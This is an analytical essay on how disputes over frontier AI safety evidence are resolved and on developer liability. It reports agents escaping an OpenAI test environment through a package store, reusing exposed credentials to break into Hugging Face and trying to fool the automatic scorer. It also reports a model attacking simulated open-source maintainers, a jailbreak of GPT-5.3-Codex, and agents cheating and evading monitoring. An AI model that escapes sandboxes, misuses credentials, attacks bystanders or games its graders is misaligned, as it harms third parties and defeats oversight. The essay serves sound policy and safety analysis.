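In September 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute published test results for a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra. The institute ran the model in a simulated environment with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are filters that screen for dangerous hacking, switched off. The people the model could attack were also simulated. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes them as maintainers of open-source software. Astra carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

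OpenAI seems to say the opposite in Astra's system card, where it wrote that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Part of its evidence was the simulation of internal coding work mentioned earlier, in which Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour over 54,218 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Socket, a software security company, accepts that Astra behaved better in those settings but points out that this doesn't show it will respect its limits everywhere. Astra was also flagged more often than its predecessor for searching for credentials.

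Both findings can be true. OpenAI's rate for Astra is about one serious flag in 1,600 tasks, while the institute's is nearly one attack in three runs, so the two tests measured different things. Ordinary coding work presumably offers few chances to attack anyone. If such a chance came up once in 10,000 tasks, and each model took it as often as it did in the institute's test, Astra would commit about 1.6 attacks over 54,218 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.3. A difference of roughly one flag would be hard to notice in the overall fall from 73 to 34 flags.

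Sampling error probably doesn't explain the institute's result. The smallest equal number of runs per model that fits both percentages is 48, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by GPT-5.6 Sol. If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The evidence would be weaker if the runs repeated only a few scenarios.

The 29.2% figure doesn't apply directly to the product OpenAI released, because customers get a later version of the model with filters that may stop some or all such attacks. The figure is more informative about what happens when the filters miss something or when someone uses the model without them, such as a thief with a stolen copy or a security firm given looser access. To learn about the product, the institute would have to run the same scenarios with the filters on. Around 300 runs without an attack would put the rate below about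 1%, and comparing the two rates would show how much of the safety comes from the filters and how much from the model.

Google had a simpler dispute in February 2026. It promises in its safety framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". An update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, scored 84.6% on a benchmark of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing ones applied, and later added that it had done further tests. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the newer model. The timing suggests this, though a reasoning mode can also raise scores by giving an old model more time to think. Google could have ended the dispute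 by publishing exactly which version it had tested and which it had released.

### Whether the evidence justifies intervention

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the model "looks awfully like" one that met the framework's Critical level for cyber ability, which requires special safeguards before development can continue. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, agreed. The break-in was accidental, but it was still evidence of ability, and arguably better than a benchmark score because the target was real. But it was only one incident, and part of OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many" well-defended systems.

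California sued OpenAI on 16 November and asked a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes the complaint's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the state was singling it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. It also pointed to the safeguards it had added and the technical and independent reports it had published.

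The two sides agree on a good deal. OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). They disagree about whether a court order is needed. OpenAI's point about new safeguards is stronger than its point about other laboratories, because a whole industry can be careless, as the court held in *The T.J. Hooper*. But the new safeguards bear mainly on whether an order is needed now, and much less on whether OpenAI took enough care in July.

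The state may have relied on these broad claims partly because its AI law didn't cover the incident. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, a Next Web article citing Politico, reports that the break-in fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. A dispute about evidence can therefore come before a judge who has no AI-specific standard to apply.

### Developers and government institutes

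In most disputes the developer decides first. It has the best access to the evidence and the most to lose from an unwelcome answer. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing a threshold could have forced the company to slow down while its rivals carried on. Gallagher, who quotes him, notes that he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions. But outsiders would find that hard to check, which is a problem even when the developer is right.

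Government institutes depend on developers for access to models, though not for income. OpenAI gave both CAISI and the UK institute early access to GPT-5.3-Codex, and the UK institute took about ten hours to develop a jailbreak that got past the model's safeguards. Given 200 tries at each request, the jailbreak succeeded at least once on 77.8% of a set of forbidden cyber requests. The decision to release the model remained with OpenAI. It published the finding in its system card and went ahead with the release, reasoning that such jailbreaks were hard to find and that its monitoring could catch people who used them.

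The UK institute published its Astra findings after OpenAI had started releasing the model. Publishing gives an institute some influence over customers and legislators, but a company that dislikes the results could allow it less access next time.

### Auditors and licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill that has not passed, would create two kinds of paid reviewer. One is an auditor, whom every large developer would hire once a year to check whether it had followed its own framework. The auditor would see unredacted records and interview staff. The developer couldn't make payment depend on the result, and neither could have a financial interest in the other.

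The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the framework itself was good enough, including for models used only inside the company. It would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer couldn't negotiate the wording first.

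The bill then sets out how the two sides should disagree:

1. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it will do about the recommendations.
2. The verifier has 7 days to give a signed opinion on whether that is adequate.
3. Within 30 days of the original report, the developer must send the government a summary that includes this opinion.

The government could also order a new assessment to reproduce a finding. If officials thought the developer had redacted too much of the public version, they could have the redactions reviewed against the full text. If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

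This would have helped in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, because an auditor would have had to state whether OpenAI had followed its framework and describe any departure from it. But neither reviewer has to approve a model before release, so the auditor's answer might have come many months later.

Developers would still choose and pay their reviewers, which gives reviewers a reason to keep their clients happy. The bill's main safeguard is that a verifier loses its licence if models it approved turn out not to have been safe enough. That threat may be weak, because a lenient verifier that approves a model with a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. Repeat assessments are a better check, since they can expose a bad review before a catastrophe happens. A verifier can also keep its licence by showing that it identified the problem and recommended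 an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This encourages honest warnings, but it might also encourage verifiers to recommend every fix they can think of, much as manufacturers might warn of every risk to avoid being sued.

More basically, Gallagher argues that an audit can only be as good as the standard behind it. Anthropic published a separate, thinner document to comply with SB 53, and she expects an auditor would probably find that the company had followed it, because it was written to be easy to follow. She would prefer something like financial accounting, where an expert body overseen by a regulator, not the companies themselves, writes the rules. She also cites the policy writer Dean Ball's argument that the technology is changing too fast for legislators to set good standards. Both points seem right. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers are a partial answer, because they would judge the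 framework itself and have to keep their methods up to date.

### The 72-hour duty in Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's draft bill has a lighter version of this system. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, developers could pay evaluators listed in a Commerce Department registry, but again the payment could not depend on the results. An evaluator that identified an imminent threat would have to tell the department within 72 hours.

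In both bills, the 72 hours start when the reviewer reaches a conclusion, which can take weeks. A reviewer who sees one alarming run and decides to do 500 more has not yet reached one. A duty to report serious suspicions as well would give the government more time but also produce more false alarms.

The draft requires a federal judge to approve any suspension. This makes a hasty or political decision less likely, because the government has to present its evidence and the developer can answer it. Export controls don't require a judge to weigh test results first. Two Anthropic models were unavailable from 12 June 2026 because of US export controls, which the government lifted on 30 June. The draft would apparently prevent the government from stopping a model that way again.

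### Embedded evaluators and courts

Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged in September 2026 to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. An embedded evaluator could see results as they arrive and notice which tests the staff decided not to run. An auditor reading documents a year later would probably miss those omissions. METR argues that outsiders need deep access to tell an improved model from one that hides its behaviour, which is a good reason to embed them. The risks are that evaluators come to see things as their hosts do, or that they find a problem and can't talk about it. The terms of the agreement therefore matter more than working on site, especially who can dismiss the evaluator and whether she can publish a finding the company disputes.

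Courts are the most independent, and they can compel a company to produce records, though obtaining those records can be contentious. California complained that OpenAI had answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications, while OpenAI said it had engaged constructively. Courts are also slow. California sued four months after the Hugging Face break-in, and by then OpenAI had replaced its main model.

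| Who decides | Access | Who pays | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Complete | Itself | Complete, including the power to leave things out |
| Government institute | What the developer offers | Taxpayers | Its own findings |
| Auditor, FRONTIER Act | Records, staff and systems, once a year | Developer, regardless of result | Developer publishes a summary and a redacted report |
| Licensed verifier, FRONTIER Act | Records, staff and systems, continuously | Developer, under conflict-of-interest rules | Reports to the government; developer publishes a redacted version |
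| Embedded evaluator | Potentially very deep | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement |
| Court | Whatever it orders the parties to produce | Taxpayers and the parties | Usually a public judgment |

No party in the table combines deep access, independence and speed. A reasonable system would probably use several of these parties, with one inside the company to notice problems early and one outside with the authority to act.

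### What makes a disagreement resolvable

A dispute about a rule is much easier to settle if the rule was precise before the results came in. OpenAI could have defined long-range autonomy as, for example, finishing at least half of 40 specified tasks that each take a skilled person a week. Both sides might still have argued about whether that was the right test, but they would have known whether GPT-5.3-Codex passed it.

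A rule with a precise numerical limit can still leave room for dispute. xAI had a rule that it would not release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. According to Gallagher, a week after publishing the rule, the company released a coding model that scored 71.9% and said the rule didn't apply to coding models. A later model scored 49%. On a test of 1,000 questions, that score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the true rate could easily be above the limit. A good rule therefore specifies which models it covers, which version people must test, and what happens when the limit falls within the margin of error.

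Developers and outside evaluators can settle disputes about what happened in a test by reading shared logs. If the developer's automatic scorer counted a run as a success and an outside evaluator counts it as a misuse of credentials, both can check what the model did. Without the logs, they can only compare percentages. Logs would also show which filters were on and which version of the model was running, which was most of what people needed to know about Deep Think.

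Repeat runs show whether two results actually disagree. Suppose the developer of the water company's agent finds 3 misused logins in 500 runs and an outside laboratory finds 9 in 500. The second rate is three times the first, but if both teams were measuring the same underlying rate, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about one time in seven. If they instead found 30 and 90 misused logins in 5,000 runs each, chance would not plausibly explain the gap, and the teams would have to look for a difference in their set-ups.

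A published dissent is useful when experts agree on the facts but disagree about how to judge them. If one of OpenAI's experts had disagreed in January about GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy, a dated note with her reasons would have shown readers whether the company had considered the problem before release. It would also have let others check her prediction later. Critics on social media can make the same argument after a release, but they haven't seen the evidence, and the company has already made its decision.

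Some disagreements will remain after all of this. Two people can accept that Astra attacks bystanders in 29.2% of unfiltered runs, that the filters stop nearly all of these attacks, and that the model is very useful to people who defend networks, yet disagree about whether to release it or wait. More runs won't settle this, because the two differ about how much risk to accept on behalf of people who never agreed to it. Someone with the authority to decide has to do so.

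## How test results become evidence against a developer, and the incentive not to test

A developer knows that a court may examine its safety tests, so it may think about a future lawsuit before deciding whether to run a test.

### From the test log to the courtroom

Suppose that a week before the water company's agent was released, an engineer messaged her manager about the three test runs in which it misused credentials. If the system card then reported no such misuse, the lawyer for the people who later fell ill could show the jury both documents.

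At first the lawyer has only the system card. American plaintiffs usually write their complaint from public documents and press reports. If the judge lets the case proceed to discovery, each side has to hand over relevant documents and make witnesses available for questioning. The developer may withhold confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice, but not the underlying facts, so copying a lawyer into the engineer's message wouldn't hide the three runs. Judges can order both sides to keep trade secrets confidential, and the public may never see much of the evidence.

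At trial, the rules of evidence slightly favour the victims. Courts generally exclude hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements offered to prove that what they assert is true. But a plaintiff may use the defendant's own statements against it. The victims can therefore read the developer's system card to the jury, while a developer relying on its own card will often need a witness who can explain the tests.

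| Record | What it can help prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Test log | The model behaved this way, and the company could have found out | Perhaps nobody read it |
| Message or internal report | Actual knowledge, with a date | The reader may have had good reason not to worry |
| System card | What the company knew and what it told the public | Often too general to show knowledge of one danger |
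| Safety framework | What the company itself thought careful conduct required | A company may promise more than the law demands |
| Rival's published test | The danger was knowable and the test was practical | The rival's model may behave differently |

After the accident, the developer might make the agent ask permission before using a login. American courts generally don't let a plaintiff use such a change to prove carelessness, because companies might then hesitate to fix their products. The plaintiff can still use it to show that the precaution was feasible, if the developer denies that. California doesn't apply this rule to strict product liability. Courts have mostly declined to protect a company's internal reviews in the same way, so a developer gets more protection for fixing a fault after an accident than for recording it beforehand.

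### Published policies and filings for investors

A developer that breaks its own safety framework isn't automatically negligent, since the framework may ask for more than reasonable care. But the breach is useful evidence, because the developer had decided the precaution was worth taking and could presumably afford it. If courts gave safety commitments too much weight, developers would probably make fewer of them.

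A company that plans to sell shares to the public has to describe the main risks to its business in a securities filing, as Anthropic did in October 2026. An injured person could cite the filing to show that the company had thought about a danger. This would be strong evidence only if the filing described a specific risk, such as agents using credentials they had no permission to use.

Investors can sue a company for leaving a risk out of its disclosures, or for presenting a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. In *In re Facebook* (2023), a federal appeals court let investors pursue a claim that Facebook had warned that user data might be misused when it knew that misuse had already occurred. A developer whose agents have broken out of a test would therefore be unwise to tell investors only that this could happen. Securities law gives companies a reason to disclose what they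 know, even though fear of injury claims gives them a reason not to.

### Raine v. OpenAI

The most detailed public allegations about testing come from the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. They sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. The account below comes from the *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's law firm, Edelson PC. The family still has to prove these allegations.

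According to the family, Altman brought the launch of GPT-4o forward to 13 May 2024, one day before a Google event. They allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. In the complaint, they attribute the one-week figure to unnamed "reports".

Other plaintiffs have repeated the claim. Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) calls Jacob Irwin's delusional disorder a "foreseeable consequence" of a decision to curtail testing, and Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) also alleges a single week of testing. Ramakrishnan lists several more. The repetition adds little evidence if all these complaints rely on the same news reports. OpenAI's dated internal test plans would be much better evidence.

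The family also alleges that OpenAI's systems tracked their son's decline. In Fortune's (2025) summary of the claim, the systems detected how serious his conversations were but didn't end them. If true, this is more damaging than any test result, because it concerns the person who died. But an automatic flag that no employee saw resembles an unread log, and no American court appears to have decided whether a developer "knows" what its own software has detected.

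The family then challenges the earlier tests using a later system card, from August 2025, in which OpenAI published scores for GPT-4o alongside those for GPT-5. According to the family, GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions in single-prompt tests, but 73.5% in conversations of several turns. The family infers that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single prompts, although it had designed the model for long conversations.

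The card appeared nearly four months after Adam's death, so it doesn't show what OpenAI knew while he was using ChatGPT. It is better evidence that the problem was knowable. If a model fails 26.5% of the time, ten independent test conversations have a 95% chance of exposing at least one failure, and holding those conversations required no scientific breakthrough. Still, the conversations in the test may have been unusually difficult, and OpenAI may have tested a different version of GPT-4o from the one Adam used.

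OpenAI came closer to admitting actual knowledge in a blog post on the day the family sued, writing that it had learned "over time" that its safeguards could become less reliable in long interactions. It didn't say when it learned this, and the family's complaint leaves open whether it was before the release or in the following months. The date matters a great deal, and discovery could reveal it.

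The family also argues that OpenAI removed a safeguard when it changed the chatbot's rules, which would show that the precaution was feasible because OpenAI had already used it. In 2022 OpenAI told the model to refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. In May 2024 it told the model not to "change or quit the conversation" when users raised mental health, and in February 2025 it moved self-harm from the list of disallowed content to a section about taking extra care. The family may be overstating the change. The 2022 rule, as the family quotes it, didn't clearly forbid all discussion of suicide, and in 2024 OpenAI also told the model to encourage people to seek support, while an abrupt refusal could itself harm someone in distress.

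Ramakrishnan quotes OpenAI's answer that it tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including with "state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health", and that the model passed, as its public scorecard showed. Both sides therefore rely on the same tests. A perfect score helps OpenAI only if it was reasonable to use single prompts to test a product that people talk to for hours. The manufacturers in *Borel* had a similar problem because their reassuring study covered too few years of exposure to detect asbestosis.

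TIME reported that the family must prove OpenAI was aware of the risks and disregarded them. That is roughly what they need to show for punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. For negligence, they need only show that OpenAI should have known of the risks. The complaint and answer don't settle any of this, because they only state what each side hopes to prove.

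### Garcia and Florida's suit

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued Google and the maker of the Character.AI chatbot over the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge held that Garcia could treat the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The judge also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was constitutionally protected speech. Because the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, the ruling did not decide what the company knew. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could consider that question.

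Florida's government sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. PPC Land (2026) counts ten claims, including negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation, public nuisance and deceptive trade practices, and reports that the state wants up to $10,000 for each violation. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) makes several allegations about reviews that didn't happen:

- In December 2022, Altman told OpenAI's board that a safety panel had approved features of GPT-4, when it had not approved some of them.
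- At the same meeting, he failed to mention a product that OpenAI had released without completing a required safety review.
- In 2023 he claimed, citing legal advice, that a model needed no safety review. OpenAI's general counsel was "confused" about where he had got that impression.

Florida claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements. It pleads everything else on "information and belief", and takes much of it from a New Yorker article based on more than a hundred interviews. A magazine article can't normally prove such facts at trial, so the state will need witnesses or OpenAI's documents.

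To show what OpenAI knew, Florida also quotes the company's published warnings. In 2023, for example, OpenAI warned that a model given unsafe input might produce advice on committing crimes. This is good evidence that OpenAI knew of the general danger, and much better evidence than Altman's 2015 remark, also quoted by Florida, that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. But a published warning is somewhat at odds with Florida's accusation, reported in the Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026), that OpenAI concealed serious risks. Florida can reply that parents see advertisements, not technical reports. If courts treat candid warnings mainly as proof of guilty knowledge, developers will have a reason to write vaguer ones.

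No American court appears to have decided, after a trial, that a developer's safety tests proved it knew or should have known a chatbot would injure someone. Ramakrishnan found no case over dangerously misaligned behaviour in which the developer argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. The developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. He thinks arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented the behaviour would invite punitive damages, since it amounts to admitting that the company released something it couldn't control.

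### Why a developer might prefer not to know

Rane, in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, argues that ordinary people can't instinctively predict how an AI system will go wrong, because its behaviour differs from human behaviour in unexpected ways. Developers could often find out with enough time and money, but they have the least incentive to do so. She overstates the problem when she writes that the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't publish any tests of how their models might misbehave, because system cards contain many. Her argument still applies to the tests developers choose not to run.

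Ramakrishnan explains how lawsuits add to the incentive not to test. Bad test results can already damage a company's reputation. They can also help a plaintiff prove that the product caused her injury and that the company knew of the danger, which may lead to punitive damages.

In the earlier example, a flaw in the model creates a 1 in 100 chance of a $1 billion loss, or $10 million on average, and a $5 million safeguard would remove the danger. If the developer never tests for the flaw and victims would have a 30% chance of winning in court, its expected liability is $3 million. If it tests and finds the flaw, ignoring the result would be reckless and probably ruinous, so it buys the safeguard for $5 million. Finding the flaw saves society $5 million on average but costs the developer $2 million. A purely selfish company would therefore rather not test, even if the test were free. With these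 figures, it would want to know about the flaw only if victims of an untested flaw had a better than 50% chance of winning.

The duty to test is supposed to raise that chance by making avoidable ignorance no excuse. But it is hard for victims to prove that the missing test would have prevented their injury. Ramakrishnan thinks courts can deal with this. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. This lets victims take their case to a jury but doesn't guarantee that they win.

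Developers have other reasons to test. They need to know what a model can do in order to sell it, and the European rules and their own frameworks commit them to some tests. Ramakrishnan cites research finding that the reputational harm from a lawsuit deters companies more than the money they lose. A company might suffer badly if a trial revealed that it had never looked for a danger. OpenAI announced that Astra might have reached its Critical level for cyber ability, which it probably would not have done if fear of lawsuits controlled its decisions.

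Ramakrishnan's evidence for the incentive comes mostly from toxic substances and other dangerous products, not from an AI developer known to have dropped a test for legal reasons. The incentive is probably strongest where no law or framework names the harm, rivals don't test for it, and victims would struggle to trace their injuries to the model. Psychological harm from chatbots met these conditions in early 2025, though there is no sign that legal fears explain OpenAI's failure to test for sycophancy. The incentive may affect what people write down more than what they test. If an engineer reports odd test runs only by phone, there is no written report for a plaintiff to use in court or for a colleague to consult when fixing the next version.

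### Making ignorance more expensive

Rane would presume that AI behaviour is unpredictable, and that nobody should use AI where its decisions could seriously harm people. Developers could rebut these presumptions by publishing detailed studies of their model's behaviour, having outsiders test it on a representative sample of real uses, and letting others check the data and code. Trusted reviewers could see anything too sensitive to publish. In the example, if a presumption raised the victims' chance of winning from 30% to 80%, not testing would cost the developer an expected $8 million, so it would want to test.

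Rane's standard for rebutting the presumption is too demanding because it asks for the "full scope" of a model's behaviour, which no developer of a general-purpose model can provide. Careful and careless developers would therefore face the same presumption, and the reward for testing would disappear. Courts could avoid this by asking whether the developer had reasonably tested for the kind of danger that injured the plaintiff.

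The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for states, would require courts to consider whether a developer's tests were reasonable in scope, rigour and independence. Developers would have to keep test results, logs and records of decisions to release a model despite identified risks for at least six years. If a developer couldn't produce the records, a court could assume that they would have counted against it, which would make having no records much less attractive.

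Under strict liability, a developer is liable for harm whether or not it took reasonable care. Gabriel Weil supports this partly because a negligence claimant must identify a precaution the developer failed to take, and some failures may arise from behaviour that current science can't predict or prevent. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model can itself be negligent if the remaining danger is too great. He is right about the law in principle, but a jury would have to weigh that danger against all the model's benefits, which is harder than deciding whether the developer should have installed an alarm or read a log.

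The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) compares developing frontier AI to blasting and storing explosives, which American law has long treated as abnormally dangerous. Its model bill would make developers strictly liable if a model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or did at least $1 billion in property damage. The bill would count total harm over any twelve months as well as harm from a single event. It would therefore cover a faulty agent that killed 20 people in each of ten hospitals, a case that California's definition might miss. Victims wouldn't need to prove a defect, and the developer couldn't defend itself by showing that the model had acted unexpectedly.

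Under strict liability, the untested flaw in the example could cost the developer up to $10 million, so the developer gains by testing for it. But Ramakrishnan points out that victims still have to prove that the model caused their harm, and that evidence of causation becomes even more dangerous to the company once fault no longer matters. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can log how a criminal used it. If it publishes the model for anyone to download, victims may never discover which model the criminal used. Strict liability could thus reward developers for releasing models for download, which is riskier. Juries would also still consider the developer's culpability when deciding punitive damages.

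Insolvency is a further problem, because no company can pay out more than it has. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer worth $5 billion whose model could do $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose between three levels of safety:

| Level of safety | Cost | Chance of disaster | Total expected cost to society | Developer's expected cost, strict liability | Developer's expected cost, negligence, if "advanced" counts as reasonable care |
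|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million | $50 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses basic safety, because it can never lose more than $5 billion. Under negligence, it chooses advanced safety, because reasonable care frees it from liability. Neither rule produces the best outcome for society. Ramakrishnan uses the example to argue for negligence, which he thinks also gives a significant incentive to adopt comprehensive safety. But on his own figures that incentive is far too small, because even if a court demanded comprehensive safety, the developer would do better to pay for basic safety and risk bankruptcy.

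Legislatures could instead penalise developers for failing to look for risks. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages when a developer injures someone and hadn't taken reasonable measures to discover and disclose the harm, or hadn't hired independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors and officers could be personally liable for the same failures. This seems the right approach because it makes developers more liable for not investigating without adding to their liability for what they find. Ramakrishnan nevertheless doubts that any change to liability can fully correct the incentive not to test.

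### Making knowledge less dangerous

Other proposals would reduce developers' exposure to liability. In April 2026, OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would limit liability for developers that publish safety reports. Such a limit rewards publication, but its effect on testing depends on its conditions. If a report qualifies no matter how little the developer tested, more thorough testing earns no extra protection. If developers lose protection only by being reckless, the limit could strengthen the incentive not to test, because recklessness is harder to show when a developer never looked for a danger than when it found one and proceeded anyway.

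The policy writer Dean Ball has proposed a more demanding exchange, in which private bodies licensed by the government would certify developers that chose to take part, and those developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Ball objects to wide liability because judges and juries would set technical standards one case at a time, after the harm, leaving developers unsure what the law required of them. This objection is serious, especially for a small company that can't afford to lose one large case. But juries already judge the design of cars and drugs, and the exchange would be worthwhile for the public only if certifiers could refuse to certify a developer.

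Ramakrishnan raises a related objection to strict liability. Developers don't capture all the benefits of a useful model, so making them pay for all of its harms could discourage releases that would do more good than harm.

Protected audits shield the test record instead of the company. Under a 2005 US law, hospitals can send analyses of medical errors to registered patient safety organisations. Plaintiffs generally can't use those analyses in court, although they can still obtain the patient's own medical records. A similar law for AI could protect an auditor's report while still letting plaintiffs obtain the test logs in discovery.

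In the worked example, however, complete protection would only keep the test from increasing the developer's liability. If victims could never learn that the developer had found the flaw, its expected liability would remain $3 million, and it would still have no financial reason to buy the $5 million safeguard. The protection would have to depend on the developer fixing the flaw or reporting it to someone who could require a fix.

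### Requiring the test

A legal requirement to test stops a developer from gaining by choosing not to test, whatever it expects a jury to do. In 2024 Ramakrishnan argued in the Wall Street Journal that direct regulation might be premature and that tort law was the better starting point. He now believes that dangerous abilities are emerging, that the law must require developers to investigate the risks, and that independent parties must have the power to check that they do it properly. He and Ball wrote in 2025 that a chief task of any regulatory regime was to help policymakers and the public understand the risks, so they agree on the need for information although they disagree about lawsuits.

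A regulator can only require tests for dangers it has thought of, and a developer could pass those tests and do no further testing. Liability would remain useful for other dangers, provided that courts didn't treat passing the required tests as proof of reasonable care.

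## What was known before AI agents broke out of tests in 2026

No court appears to have decided what a developer should have known about an AI agent that escaped from a test. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a good example to apply the legal standards to, because OpenAI has published a detailed record of what its staff saw and when.

### The break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a hidden text called a flag. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking so that it could measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they could install software from an internal package store that was connected to the internet.

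Starting on 8 July, agents got out through flaws in the store, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. They found login details that people had left exposed online and used some of them to break into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an internal research model, which OpenAI never meant to release and which caused most of the damage.

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count about 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks, and they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool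 it. They believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, but OpenAI's version did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

According to Dubach, Hugging Face cut off the intruder on 13 July and later published a log of 17,613 actions. It announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI says a security alert on 19 July led its staff to the agents, and that they linked the agents to the attack on Hugging Face the next day.

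The independent report can't settle what OpenAI knew beforehand, because OpenAI limited the report's scope to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded the earlier incidents in training and the company's response. Most of the evidence about what staff knew therefore comes from OpenAI. The company has an interest in how the events are portrayed, but little reason to invent warnings that it missed.

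### What OpenAI's staff had seen

The trouble started in training on 8 May, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files it couldn't reach because OpenAI had blocked its internet access. It tried to get out through the package store and failed. On 12 May another agent left a note in the store asking for a missing file, and other agents soon found such notes and added their own. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through the store. On the same day, agents in a separate project used exposed Hugging Face logins to create a page on the site.

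Around that time, an internal team saw some cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. Six weeks later, the leaders of incident response still didn't know about the board or understand its importance.

On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged an agent scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the store to exchange messages and to get into other systems. On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

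Agents took over the store on 3 July, and their traffic knocked it offline the next day. This time responders found the takeover. They rebuilt the store, removed the shared password the agents had used and reported the flaw to the manufacturer. Cyber tests restarted on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again at 00:06 UTC.

Other possible warnings are less well documented. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters article in The Straits Times, describes notes that an agent left for later versions of itself, as well as earlier tests in which monitoring had been disconnected. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports California's claim that agents entered foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. These reportedly include an Australian Medicare portal, which agents accessed in June.

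Before July, METR also published a 320-page report on frontier AI risk, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. According to SuanNi's summary in *Can AI Go Rogue?*, the report found that agents often cheated and exploited gaps in monitoring, and that they could secretly start limited "rogue deployments", though these didn't survive a thorough investigation.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Who knew at the time | Resemblance to July | Quality of the evidence |
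|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before July | METR's frontier risk report | The four companies, then the public | Moderate: cheating and evasion, but no attack on an outside company | Published study, here through a secondary summary |
| 8–13 May | Agents try to get out and start leaving notes | No sign that staff noticed | High: blocked tasks and the same store | OpenAI's own report |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet; some use Hugging Face logins | One team saw the board and some internet access | Very high | OpenAI's own report, though it doesn't show that the team knew about the logins |
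| June | METR finds that GPT-5.6 Sol cheats more than any public model it had tested | The public | Moderate: one of the two models, but no outside target | Published test |
| June | Reported access to an Australian Medicare portal | Unclear | High: a real outside system | Weak on dates and on OpenAI's knowledge |
| 27 June | Alert traced to agents in ExploitGym | Responders on call | Very high: the same test | OpenAI's own report |
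| 4–5 July | Agents' takeover of the store comes to light | Incident responders | Very high | OpenAI's own report |
| Before July, undated | Notes on escaping OpenAI's constraints | Unclear | Possibly high | Three unnamed sources |
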